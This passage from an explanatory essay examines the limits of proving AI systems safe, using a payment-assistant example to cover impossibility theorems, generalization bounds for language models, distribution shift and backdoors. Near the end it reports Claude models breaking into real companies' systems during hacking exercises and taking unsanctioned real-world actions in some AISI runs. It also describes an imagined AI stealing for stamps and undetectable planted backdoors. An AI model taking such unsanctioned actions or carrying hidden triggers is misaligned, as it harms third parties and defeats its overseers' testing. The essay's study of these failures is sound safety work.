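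Other researchers have changed the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces the obstacle to combining three common assumptions about knowledge and belief with sentences that refer to themselves, and presents two logics that avoid it. Replacing proof with probability is not enough by itself, since Soares and Fallenstein report that many of the obstacles carry over to early probabilistic logics.

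Limiting the length of proofs does not avoid Löb's theorem either, since a bounded version still holds, but that version can be useful. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) considers a program that cooperates only if it finds a proof, within a length limit, that its opponent will cooperate. When two copies of the program play each other and the limit is large enough, the bounded theorem guarantees that both find the proof and cooperate.

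The payment assistant can avoid this obstacle more simply. If version 2 must still send every payment through the three-line routine, version 1 can prove from the code that it does, without assuming that version 2 reasons well. The obstacle remains for tasks where no simple check exists and the successor's reasoning is the only safeguard.

The same example shows the limits of a theorem Gumbau Mezquita proves about self-modification. For certain ways of modifying programs, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next modification will preserve its safety status. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that lasting safety can be certified only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. But the theorem applies only if the modification turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. If every new version has to keep the routine, no modification does that, so the assistant can go on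 changing how it reads invoices and the consent rule still provably holds.

### Incompressible strings and the NIST proof

Two recent papers derive limits on AI safety from Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity K(x) of a string of bits x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. A million zeros have low complexity because a short loop can print them, while a million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity close to a million. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that a sound formal system can prove K(x) > n only for n below some limit, although infinitely many strings have a complexity above that limit.

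In April 2026, Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, applied this to policy compliance. Let x encode an input, the AI's output and the policy, and let P(x) mean that the output complies. Hasan proves that for any sound formal system whose proofs a program can list, and for all large enough n, the system proves no statement of the form

$$P(x) \wedge K(x) > n.$$

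Suppose the system did prove such a statement with n at 1 million. A program could list all proofs, stop at the first that proves a statement of this form, and print the x it mentions. If the program took 10,000 bits, plus 20 to write down n, it would output x in 10,020 bits, although the system had proved that this takes more than a million.

Hasan then draws the corollary that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases of high complexity. This doesn't follow, because the system fails to prove K(x) > n, while the company only needs a proof of P(x). For example, a policy might forbid payments above the approved amount. A case might contain a million random bits of message text, a payment of $40 and an approval for $50. A checker can certify this case by comparing 40 with 50, however incompressible the message is. It can certify every compliant case the same way, so the corollary is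 false for this policy. Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each output, but a fixed checker can accept such proofs only for cases that a fixed verifier can certify.

On 9 June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a similar proof, which Vassilev (2025) had set out six months earlier in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*. NIST (2026) described the proof as extending Gödel's logic to AI and as supporting a security model of continuous monitoring and updating. Vassilev treats an AI as aligned if it processes acceptable prompts and blocks those its policy forbids. The theorem is that for any checker there is a truth it cannot verify. Vassilev concludes that some prompts will get past any policy.

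The proof uses the true statement "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n", where x is a forbidden prompt. This is Chaitin's unprovable statement again, and it concerns how far the prompt can be compressed, not whether it is harmful. Suppose a policy forbids every prompt containing the word "bomb". A filter that searches for the word will catch all of them, including those whose complexity nobody can prove. The theorem still holds for this policy, so it cannot imply that forbidden prompts get through.

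Vassilev gives a second version for real systems, which accept prompts only up to some length. In one of its two cases, the statement about x is false, so it is not an example of a true statement that the checker cannot prove.

Monitoring and updating is still sensible advice, because attackers keep finding new prompts that work. A theorem supporting it would have to rely on a definition of harmfulness that makes it hard to decide whether a prompt is harmful. For example, a policy might forbid any prompt containing a program that would ever make an unauthorised payment. By Rice's theorem, no filter could block exactly these prompts, although a filter could stop all of them by blocking every prompt that contains a program.

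### The "Alignment Trap"

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) presents five "pillars of impossibility". The best supported concerns how long verification takes. Any logical formula with m true-or-false variables can be turned into a policy that acts safely on an m-bit input if the formula is true there and unsafely if it is false. The policy is perfectly safe exactly if the formula is true for all 2ᵐ inputs, and deciding this for every formula is coNP-complete. A single counterexample quickly shows that such a policy is unsafe, but nobody knows a fast method that proves safety for every policy that is safe.

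This result is about worst cases. Some policies are very hard to verify, while others, like the three-line routine, take a minute. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) likewise describes the result as identifying settings where verification is coNP-complete, and reports it alongside similar results on how hard neural networks are to verify.

The theorem applies only to tolerances below 2⁻ᵐ for m-bit inputs, which means less than one failing input among all possible inputs. Yao argues that the difficulty extends to realistic tolerances, such as one failure in a billion, but the theorem doesn't cover one in a billion once inputs have 30 bits or more. A statistical test of that tolerance is still possible, but 95% confidence would take about 3 billion cases without a failure, or 300 days of payments.

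Yao defends the focus on worst cases by arguing, much as Omohundro does, that a capable AI will seek out the rare inputs on which safeguards fail. But the theorem is about the programs that are hardest to verify, and an AI that searches for harmful inputs does not make an easy program harder to verify. Yao's argument would apply if the AI wrote the programs and tried to get the checker to accept a harmful one. In that case, the company could refuse any program that came without a proof.

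Yao also claims that safe settings of a network's parameters have no volume in the space of all settings, so that training has no chance of finding one. The proof gives each setting a safety margin, counts a setting as safe if its margin is at least ε, and assumes that the margin varies continuously. But if some setting has a margin of 2ε, all settings close enough to it have margins above ε, so the safe settings do have volume. In Yao's experiment, 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372%) met the safety threshold. If such policies had no volume, the expected number would be zero. A further theorem, that training paths almost never meet the safe set, assumes as an axiom that the set is thin.

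Another argument relies on counting functions. Four input bits give 16 possible cases, and there are 65,536 functions that answer yes or no in each case. Yao assumes that exactly one of these functions is safe. Suppose instead that each case is a payment request and that the owner has consented in 8 of the 16. Any function that refuses the other 8 is safe, whatever it does with the first 8, so 256 of the 65,536 functions are safe, or one in 256. Training also does not pick functions at random.

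In the last argument about verification, Yao describes a policy with a hidden cryptographic trigger and claims that detecting the trigger takes exponential effort. But the trigger fires on about half of all inputs, so twenty random tests would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of missing it.

### Applying the test to a claimed proof

A reader should first check the impossibility theorem's quantifier. If the theorem shows that no method works for all systems, it may still be possible to prove one system safe. If it shows that some system is unsafe or unverifiable, that system may not be the company's. The reader should then check whether the claimed proof relies on anything the theorem proves impossible.

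| The company's claim | Does its proof need something forbidden? |
|---|---|
| Our scanner correctly sorts every program that customers could submit into safe and unsafe. | Yes, by Rice's theorem, unless the programs have a time limit or use a restricted language. |
| Our scanner never approves an unsafe program, though it rejects some safe ones. | No. |
| Every payment passes through a routine that checks for a signed approval. | No. The proof concerns one routine. |
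| Each version of the assistant has proved that it can trust whatever the next version proves. | Yes, by Löb's theorem, if both versions use the same standard formal system. |

A theorem about "some system" can still defeat a claim that relies on a general method. Yao proves, correctly, that for any finite set of tests there is a policy that passes them all and causes a catastrophe on some other input. If the company's whole argument is "it passed our tests, so it is safe on every input", it cannot reply that its assistant is probably not that policy, because the inference must work for every policy and it fails for the one Yao constructs.

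## Bounding the error on data like the training data

Passing tests cannot show that the payment assistant is safe on every input, but it can show that the assistant rarely fails on new cases like those tested. Learning theory can put an upper limit on this failure rate in two ways, which *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* (2025) calls test-set bounds and train-set bounds. The company would calculate a test-set bound from cases it kept out of training, and a train-set bound from the same cases it used to train the assistant.

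### Testing on fresh cases

The figure of 3 in a million is the failure rate at which the assistant would still have a 5% chance of passing every test. For $n$ independent tests without a failure, this rate is about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. The company would need 30 million tests without a failure to lower the rate allowed by this bound from 30 wrong payments a day to one.

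The same reasoning works when some tests fail. With one failure the bound is about $4.7/n$, and with ten it is about $17/n$. So a company that finds ten wrong payments among its million test cases can be 95% confident that the rate is below 17 in a million. But if it repairs those ten faults, it cannot use the same million cases to bound the repaired assistant's error rate, because the repaired assistant depends on them.

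Choosing between versions weakens the result too. Suppose engineers try 1,000 versions of the assistant on the same million cases and release one that passes them all. If every version had a true failure rate of 3 in a million, about 50 of them would pass by luck. The union bound corrects for this, because it limits the probability that at least one of several events happens to at most the sum of their probabilities. If each bad version has at most a 0.005% chance of passing by luck, the chance that any of the 1,000 does is at most 5%. The upper bound on the failure rate then rises from 3 to $\ln(1000/0.05)$, or about 9.9, in a million. It grows only with the logarithm of the number of versions, so testing 1,000 versions instead of one roughly triples it.

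### Counting every network that training could have produced

Training chooses among far more than a thousand candidate networks, one for each setting of the parameters that the computer could store, and it picks one that does well on the training cases. Let $H$ be the set of all these networks, called the hypothesis class. Let $R(h)$ be the average loss of network $h$ on new cases, and $\widehat{R}(h)$ its average loss on $m$ independent training cases. Each loss lies between 0 and 1, for example 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one.

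1. Take one network $h$, chosen before anyone draws the data. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its training loss is misleadingly low by $t$ or more:
$$\Pr\big[R(h)\ge\widehat{R}(h)+t\big]\le e^{-2mt^2}.$$
2. By the union bound, the chance that this happens to any network in $H$ is at most $|H|\,e^{-2mt^2}$.
3. Set this equal to $\delta$ and solve for $t$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every network in $H$ satisfies
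$$R(h)\le\widehat{R}(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln|H|+\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

Since the inequality holds for all the networks simultaneously, it holds for the one that training produces, even though that network depends on the data. The square root accounts for this dependence.

For large networks, the theorem needs a very large amount of independent data to give a useful bound. A network with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each has $2^{112\text{ billion}}$ possible settings, so $\ln|H|$ is about 78 billion. If the training data are a billion independent documents, the square root is about 6.2, and the theorem guarantees an error rate of at most 620%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%. If the documents contain ten trillion tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes) and every token counted as an independent case, the square root would fall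 to about 0.06. But tokens depend on the ones before them, and *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes web-scale text in general as violating independent sampling.

Even 0.06 would be useless for payments, since 6% of 10 million is 600,000 wrong payments a day. If a network makes no errors in training, the argument behind the rule of three can replace Hoeffding's inequality and give a better bound on the failure rate, $(\ln|H|+\ln(1/\delta))/m$. To reach 3 in a million this way, the 7-billion-parameter network would need to handle about 26,000 trillion independent training cases without error. Collecting them at 10 million payments a day would take 7 million years, whereas the test on fresh cases needed a tenth of a day's payments.

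In theory, though, every finite class is PAC-learnable, which means that for any $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, some finite number of independent cases is enough, whatever the distribution, to find a function whose error is within $\epsilon$ of the best in the class with probability at least $1-\delta$. The definition doesn't limit how large that number can be.

### Networks that can fit random labels

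If parameters could be any real numbers, $|H|$ would be infinite and the finite-class bound would not apply. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis found a measure of a class's flexibility that does not depend on counting its members. This measure, the VC dimension, is the largest number of cases that a class of yes-or-no functions can label in every possible way. For example, the class of rules "approve any payment of at most $t$ dollars" has VC dimension 1. A rule in this class can approve or refuse a $40 payment, but no rule in it can refuse $40 and approve $50. A class of yes-or-no functions is PAC-learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

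In VC bounds, the VC dimension plays roughly the role of $\ln|H|$. Dziugaite and Roy (2017) point out in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* that a neural network's VC dimension is typically at least its number of parameters. A VC bound is therefore vacuous until there are at least as many training cases as parameters. They used 55,000 training images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and a network with only 72 neurons in its first layer already has more parameters than that.

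In practice, networks with far more parameters than training cases often do well on new cases. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed why this puzzled theorists. They replaced every label in CIFAR10, a set of images in ten classes, with a random one and trained standard networks on the images. A network with 1.6 million parameters reached 100% accuracy on the random labels, but only 9.8% on new images, about the same as guessing. Trained on the true labels, the same network again reached 100% in training and got 86% of new images right. On the larger ImageNet collection, a network fitted 95% of about a million random labels from 1,000 categories.

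Any bound that depends only on the class of networks and the number of cases must hold for both sets of labels. With the random labels, the gap in error between training and new cases was 90 percentage points, so such a bound must allow a gap of about 90 points for the true labels too, where the actual gap was 14. Likewise, if someone set the payment assistant's consent labels by tossing coins, a large enough network could memorise them all and still get about half of new requests wrong.

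The experiment counts against the idea that networks did well on true labels because training can reach only a small set of simple networks. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains, if the set were that small, no network in it could have fitted the random labels, and the training error would have been high. Zhang and colleagues also tried standard techniques for discouraging memorisation, such as keeping the weights small. These improved accuracy somewhat, but networks did well without them, and some fitted random labels even with them. A useful bound therefore has to take into account the particular network that training found.

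### Compression and PAC-Bayes bounds

The union bound gave every network an equal share, $\delta/|H|$, of the permitted chance of failure. The shares need not be equal. Before seeing the data, someone can assign each network a weight $P(h)$, as long as the weights add up to at most 1. If network $h$ gets the share $\delta P(h)$, the same three steps give

$$R(h)\le\widehat{R}(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2m}}.$$

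The weights $P$ are called the prior. If training finds a network to which the prior gave a large weight, the bound is tight.

A compression bound gives more weight to networks with short descriptions. Researchers fix a file format in advance and give a network that fits in $C$ bits a weight of about $2^{-C}$. Then $\ln(1/P(h))$ is about $C\ln 2$, plus a small term for marking where the file ends. A 7-billion-parameter network that nobody can compress takes 112 billion bits, so with a billion independent documents the penalty is again a vacuous 6.2. If the same network fitted in 10 million bits, the penalty would be about 0.06.

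Compression also explains the random labels. A network that has memorised $m$ coin flips almost certainly needs a file of about $m$ bits or more, because one can recover the flips from the file. The penalty is therefore at least $\sqrt{(\ln 2)/2}$, or about 0.59, which is more than the 50% error of guessing. A network that has found a simple pattern in true labels can have a much shorter file.

The sharpest form of this result is the Occam's razor bound. According to *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds*, John Langford proved that nobody can improve it without extra information, so a smaller penalty requires more data or a better prior. Gan and colleagues describe an extension to several related tasks that also reduces the penalty, because the bits for the shared part of the networks count only once while the cases from all the tasks count towards $m$.

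The PAC-Bayes theorem, which David McAllester published in 1999, replaces the single network with a probability distribution $Q$ over networks. Each time the system handles a case, it draws its parameters afresh from $Q$. The penalty depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$, a measure of how far $Q$ has moved from the prior: it is the average, over networks drawn from $Q$, of $\ln(Q/P)$. In the version that Dziugaite and Roy use, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $Q$ satisfies

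$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\widehat{R}(Q)\,\|\,R(Q)\big)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(m/\delta)}{m-1}.$$

Here $\widehat{R}(Q)$ and $R(Q)$ are the average error rates in training and on new cases, and the left-hand side is the divergence between two biased coins with those probabilities. A weaker form looks more familiar:

$$R(Q)\le\widehat{R}(Q)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(m/\delta)}{2(m-1)}}.$$

Drawing the parameters at random lowers the penalty if small changes to them do little harm. If a parameter works equally well anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6, $Q$ can spread over that range and stay closer to the prior than if it fixed the value to many decimal places.

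Dziugaite and Roy used this effect to compute the first non-vacuous bounds for deep networks with more parameters than training cases. Their networks had between 326,000 and 2.4 million parameters and were trained to distinguish the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. The researchers trained each network as usual, centred the prior on its random starting parameters, and then used gradient descent again to find a $Q$ that made the bound small.

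For one network, the divergence was 5,144, about 0.094 per training image. Its noisy version misclassified 2.8% of the training images, and the highest true error rate compatible with those two figures is 16.1%. The bounds for all the networks trained on true labels were between 16% and 22%. For a network trained on random labels, the penalty alone was 135%.

A test on held-out images gave a bound of about 3% for the same task. The 16% bound also applies only to a network that adds random noise to its parameters each time it runs, so it would not cover an assistant that the company trained and released in the ordinary way.

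### Bounds for language models

A language model predicts the next token, and its loss is usually $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave the actual next token. Guessing uniformly among about 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 15.6 bits per token, so any bound above that is vacuous. Hoeffding's inequality applies only to bounded losses, but this loss has no upper limit because a model can give the true token a probability close to zero. Researchers therefore mix a little uniform guessing into the model's predictions, which caps the loss.

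Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues obtained the first such bounds in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), for models with 124 million to 849 million parameters. They counted whole documents as the independent cases. To keep the files short enough, they let training move the parameters in only a limited number of directions from a random start. For the smallest model, the bound was 12.1 bits per token, and the bound on how often its first choice of next token was wrong was 96.4%.

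The compressed models often wrote ungrammatical text. On held-out text, an ordinary model scored 4.35 bits and a compressed model of the same size scored 10.53, where lower is better. But the ordinary model's bound was 70.8 bits, much higher than the compressed model's.

A year later, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, found a valid way to count tokens instead of documents. They compared each token's loss with its expected value given all the earlier tokens. These differences tend to cancel out even though the tokens depend on one another, and Azuma's inequality limits their sum much as Hoeffding's does for independent cases. With 1.2 trillion tokens to divide by, they only had to round each parameter to about 2 bits, and the models could still write good text. For Meta's LLaMA2-7B, the bound on the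 loss was 4.28 bits per token, and the model's first choice of token could be wrong at most 47.5% of the time.

The version with 70 billion parameters had a worse bound, 58.3%. At 2 bits per parameter, the formula gives a penalty of about 6 percentage points for the smaller model and 20 for the larger one, and this difference outweighs the larger model's better predictions.

The theorem bounds the model's average prediction error if the next token were drawn again for each context in the data set. After "The owner has agreed to", for instance, the writer might have put "pay" or "the". The theorem does not cover contexts outside the data set, and every message gives the payment assistant a new context. Lotfi and colleagues found that an estimate of the quantity they bound had a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks across several GPT-2 models. That suggests the quantity is informative,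 but the guarantee does not extend to those tasks.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) bounded the same quantity in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* and studied how the bound changes as models grow. Developers who want the best model for a fixed amount of computing use about 20 training tokens per parameter, whatever the model's size. At this fixed ratio, the loss of larger models varies less from token to token, and rounding their parameters does less damage, so the bound improves with size.

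In a typical example, the theorem guarantees that expected loss exceeds training loss by at most 1.8 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits). The training loss is about 2, so the expected loss is at most about 3.8, compared with about 11 for random guessing. These losses correspond to a geometric mean probability for the true next token of about 14% in training and a guaranteed minimum of about 2% in expectation. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that a bound on the quality of the text a model generates may matter more than a bound on its next-token loss.

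For a safety case, the most relevant result so far is a bound on how often a model completes its task. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) further trained Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, with rewards based on answers that a program could check. The PAC-Bayes argument holds however the final network is found, so they first trained a "teacher" version with many adjustable numbers, then trained a "student" with only 3,984 of them to imitate it, and rounded each of these to one of five values.

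The mathematics student differed from the original model by a file of just 7,726 bits. With 456,285 training questions, the main penalty is

$$\sqrt{\frac{7726\ln 2+2\ln 7726+\ln(1/0.05)}{2\times 456285}}\approx 0.077,$$

or about 8 percentage points. After smaller corrections for the randomness of the answers and for evaluating only a sample of questions, the guaranteed accuracy in the four areas was 6 to 11 points below the measured accuracy. It was 9 to 51 points above the accuracy of the original model.

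The calculation does not count the original 4 billion parameters because it assumes they were fixed before anyone drew the questions. That assumption would fail if the original model had already seen some of the questions in its earlier training, which is hard to rule out when the questions are public. Zhu and colleagues also note that nobody has shown such extreme compression to work for the much larger models in practical use.

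Other researchers avoid counting parameters. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bases its bound on the number of features active inside the network, about 16,000 for Google's Gemma-2B. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) covers developers who leave the model unchanged and search only for a better prompt, the text that tells it what to do. There are about $e^{541}$ possible prompts of 50 tokens. The finite-class penalty for choosing among them is under 2 percentage points with a million independent cases, but 117 with 200 cases, which is too large for a useful bound. The paper therefore uses more informative priors when data is limited.

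| Work | Model | What the theorem limits | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-2 style, 124 million parameters | Loss per token on new documents | 12.1 bits (guessing: 15.6) |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2024 | LLaMA2, 7 billion | Loss on redrawn next tokens in known contexts | 4.3 bits (guessing: 15.0) |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2024 | LLaMA2, 70 billion | The same | 6.4 bits (guessing: 15.0) |
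| *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* | Gemma, 2 billion | Loss per token | 13.6 bits (guessing: 18.0) |
| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen3.5, 4 billion | Accuracy on new tasks of the same kind | 6 to 11 points below measured accuracy |

### What the bound is worth in a safety case

Each of these theorems limits the average of one loss over one distribution. Suppose the company has shown that at most 3 in a million payments lack consent. The assistant could still pay every forged invoice in one particular format, if such invoices make up 3 in a million cases. All 30 wrong payments a day might then fall on a single supplier's customers. The guarantee may also fail if the distribution shifts.

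The choice of loss matters even more for the language-model bounds. Suppose the assistant writes 1,000 tokens about each request and one of them is the decision to pay. If it got every decision wrong and everything else right, its error rate per token would be 0.1%. No bound yet proved on a large model's average next-token loss comes close to excluding this. Lotfi and colleagues also found looser bounds for the LLaMA2 models that Meta had tuned for conversation than for the untuned ones. Tuning that makes a model more useful as an assistant can loosen its bound, because the bound is on how well the model predicts ordinary text.

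A company can choose a loss closer to what it cares about, such as people's ratings of the assistant's decisions. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) proves a PAC-Bayes bound for losses computed from human feedback. The bound limits error relative to what people actually want only under added conditions that connect the feedback loss and the data to what they want.

A test on new cases has the same three limits but gives a much tighter bound, which doesn't depend on how many parameters the network has or whether anyone can compress it. The company can test the entire assistant, including the software that sends the money, and can score each case by whether the owner really consented. Zhu and colleagues prove a version of this bound for their own setting. If the developers choose the model without looking at the new questions, the bound no longer includes a term for the size of the model's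 file. With 4,096 new questions and 64 answers to each, their formula gives a penalty of about 2.4 percentage points, compared with about 11 for the bound from 456,285 training questions.

This advantage is general. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* reports that the best train-set bounds for neural networks remain significantly weaker than estimates from held-out data. Train-set bounds should do best when data are so scarce that holding some back for testing would harm training. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (Foong, 2021) tested this on datasets of about 30 examples, using artificial tasks simple enough for a computer to search for the best possible prior and form of bound. The PAC-Bayes bounds matched a commonly used test-set bound, but the sharpest test-set bounds still gave better guarantees.

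A train-set bound needs correct labels for the training cases, so the company must still find out which owners consented. The bound helps engineers compare many versions on the same data, because it holds for all of them at once. It can also help explain why a network with billions of parameters has learned a pattern instead of memorising its examples. But if the company can set aside a million correctly labelled payments, a train-set bound will not improve on the figure of 3 in a million.

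## Extending the bound to rare events and new conditions

The figure of 3 in a million applies to new payments from the same distribution as the test cases. But suppliers redesign their invoices, new kinds of customer sign up, and fraudsters look for requests that the company did not test. The guarantee weakens as the payments in use differ more from the test cases.

### Two bounds for a changed distribution

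Let $S$ be the distribution of test cases and $T$ the distribution of cases in use. Each case includes everything the assistant can see and whether the owner actually consented. Let $B$ be the set of cases in which the assistant pays without consent. Its failure rate is $S(B)$ in testing and $T(B)$ in use.

The total variation distance between $S$ and $T$ is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of cases. Since $B$ is one such set,

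$$T(B)\le S(B)+\mathrm{TV}(S,T).$$

With a distance of 0.01, the company can guarantee a failure rate of at most 0.010003, or about 100,000 wrong payments a day. The failure rate can get about that high. If 1% of the cases in use are a new kind of fraud that the test did not contain, and the assistant makes the payment every time, the distance is 0.01 and the fraudsters receive 100,000 payments a day.

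The other bound applies if no case is more than $w$ times likelier in use than in testing. Adding up the probabilities of all the cases in $B$ gives

$$T(B)=\sum_{x\in B}T(x)\le\sum_{x\in B}w\,S(x)=w\,S(B).$$

With $w=100$, the limit rises from 3 to 300 in a million, or 3,000 wrong payments a day.

The two bounds can differ greatly for the same change. Suppose electricity bills were 10% of the test cases but are 20% of the cases in use, while everything else stays in proportion. The total variation distance is 0.1, so the first bound allows a million wrong payments a day. No case has become more than twice as likely, so the second allows only 60.

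$w$ is infinite if any case that occurs in use could not have occurred in the test. It can also be very large for text. If each of the 100 tokens in a message is 10% more likely in use than in testing, given the tokens before it, the whole message is $1.1^{100}$, or about 14,000, times as likely. The bound then allows more than 400,000 wrong payments a day. The proof requires the ratio only for $B$ as a whole. That ratio may be far smaller than $w$, but the company doesn't know which cases are in $B$.

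A company that knew the ratio for every case could instead weight each test result by that ratio. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) describes bounds for classifiers trained with such weights. These bounds assume that the same input has the same chance of each label in both distributions. That assumption fails when a thief writes exactly what the owner would have written.

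### When the new cases have no labels

After release, the company has plenty of new messages but often does not know which owners consented. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a bound for this situation. They point out that nobody can accurately estimate the total variation distance from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. They therefore measure only differences that matter to the class $H$ of rules that the learner might choose:

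$$d=2\sup_{h,h'\in H}\big|\Pr_S[h\ne h']-\Pr_T[h\ne h']\big|.$$

This compares how often two rules disagree in testing with how often they disagree in use, for the pair of rules where the gap is largest. Writing $R_S(h)$ and $R_T(h)$ for the error rates of rule $h$ in testing and in use, the theorem is that every $h$ in $H$ satisfies

$$R_T(h)\le R_S(h)+\tfrac12 d+\lambda.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the smallest value of $R_S+R_T$ that any single rule in $H$ achieves. Call that rule $h^*$. The proof takes three steps.

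1. If $h$ is wrong about a case in use, then either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree. So $R_T(h)\le R_T(h^*)+\Pr_T[h\ne h^*]$.
2. By the definition of $d$, the two rules disagree in use at most $\tfrac12 d$ more often than in testing.
3. If they disagree about a test case, at least one of them is wrong. So $\Pr_S[h\ne h^*]\le R_S(h)+R_S(h^*)$.

The company can estimate $d$ without knowing who consented, by training a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. The better the classifier does, the larger $d$ is. Ben-David and colleagues add a term to the bound to cover the sampling error in this estimate. For the simple class of rules "approve any payment of at most $t$ dollars", which has a VC dimension of 1, the term is about 0.8% with 10 million unlabelled cases from each distribution and 95% confidence. That alone raises the bound by 77,000 wrong payments a day. For a network with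 billions of parameters, the term is far above 100%.

Unlabelled data provide no information about $\lambda$. Suppose that after deployment, thieves with stolen phones send 1% of requests and write exactly as the owners would. The messages look the same as those in testing, so $d$ is zero. An assistant that made no errors in testing will be wrong about 1% of requests, or 100,000 a day. No rule based only on the messages can do better, so $\lambda$ is 0.01.

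*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) makes the same point in general terms: even a perfect match between the two input distributions may not be enough. Researchers often assume that $\lambda$, the lowest joint error, is tiny, but *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites measurements that count against this. One popular method makes $d$ small by training a network to represent old and new cases in ways that a classifier cannot tell apart. The lowest joint error was much higher on those representations than on those of an ordinary pretrained network.

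To measure $\lambda$, the company would have to find out which owners consented to the payments made while the system is in use. If it can do that, it can run a new test on those payments and doesn't need this bound.

### Rules that agree on every training case

Distribution shift is especially dangerous when a network has learned a rule that only happens to match the intended one on the training data. In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, Cotra imagines training a network to recognise "thneebs", using examples that are all red and the same shape. If people then had to choose between a red object of a different shape and an object of the same shape in a different colour, most would choose by shape. Researchers have found that neural networks usually choose by colour. Both rules fit every training example, so the network has made no logical error.

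This problem is called goal misgeneralisation when a system carries the wrong aim into new conditions. In the payment assistant's training data, every approval might have come from the owner's usual email address. A network that learned to look for "a reply from the usual address" would then score as well in training as one that learned to look for "the owner agreed", but it would mistake an automatic holiday reply for approval.

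In Ben-David's bound, the term $d$ accounts for this failure. A correct rule exists, so $\lambda$ can be zero, and the test error is also zero. But the learned rule and the correct one, which agreed throughout testing, now disagree about automatic replies. Unlike the change in the stolen-phone example, this one is visible in unlabelled data, so an engineer who compared new messages with old ones could notice it before any customer complained.

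New capabilities can also expose such a difference. Manfred, a commenter on Soares's 2015 post for MIRI, imagined an AI that wants stamps. While it is weak, it can only buy them. As it becomes more capable, it could steal money for stamps or print its own. Many sets of preferences lead to the same harmless behaviour when an AI has few options, so testers cannot learn from the weak version which set it has.

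### Failures too rare to test for

A failure rate of one in a billion would mean one wrong payment every hundred days. Confirming such a rate takes about 3 billion tests without a failure, and a million tests would miss a fault this rare 99.9% of the time.

Such a fault can still matter more than all the others together. Suppose an ordinary wrong payment costs $200, but one case in a billion sets off a chain of transfers that costs $10 billion. If at most 3 payments in a million fail, ordinary failures add at most $0.0006 to the average cost of a payment, while the catastrophe adds $10. An error rate doesn't reflect this difference because it counts each as one failure. The company could bound the average cost instead, but a million tests without a failure can't rule out a 3-in-a-million chance of losing $10 billion, so the bound would be $30,000 per payment.

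Deliberately testing dangerous cases takes far fewer tests. If forged approvals make up at most one case in a million, then 3,000 forgery tests without a failure show with 95% confidence that the assistant accepts at most one forgery in a thousand. Forgeries then cause a wrong payment in at most one case in a billion. But forgers can make forgeries more common, and the calculation leaves out any danger that nobody thought to list.

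Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives an example of rare failures in practice. Claude models broke into real companies' systems during hacking exercises. They had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. Anthropic later found a fourth in transcripts that this scan had missed, and then searched about 481 million transcripts without finding another as serious. The four incidents amount to about one per 120 million transcripts.

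The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. This figure and the average over the 481 million transcripts come from different mixes of models and tasks. In most of those transcripts, the model probably had no chance to attack anyone, so the average is weak evidence of how models behave when they have one. If such chances become more common in use, $w$ is large.

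### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A malicious developer can plant failures that are far harder to find than those that arise by chance. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a network for approving loans. The network does well on the bank's own test cases, but the firm has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount.

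They proved that a developer can use digital signatures to add such a backdoor to any classifier. Only someone with the key can feasibly produce an input that sets it off. A tester who can submit inputs and see the outputs, but has no key, cannot feasibly find even one input on which the altered network differs from the original. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. This assumption is unproved but standard, and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes it as the minimal assumption of cryptography.

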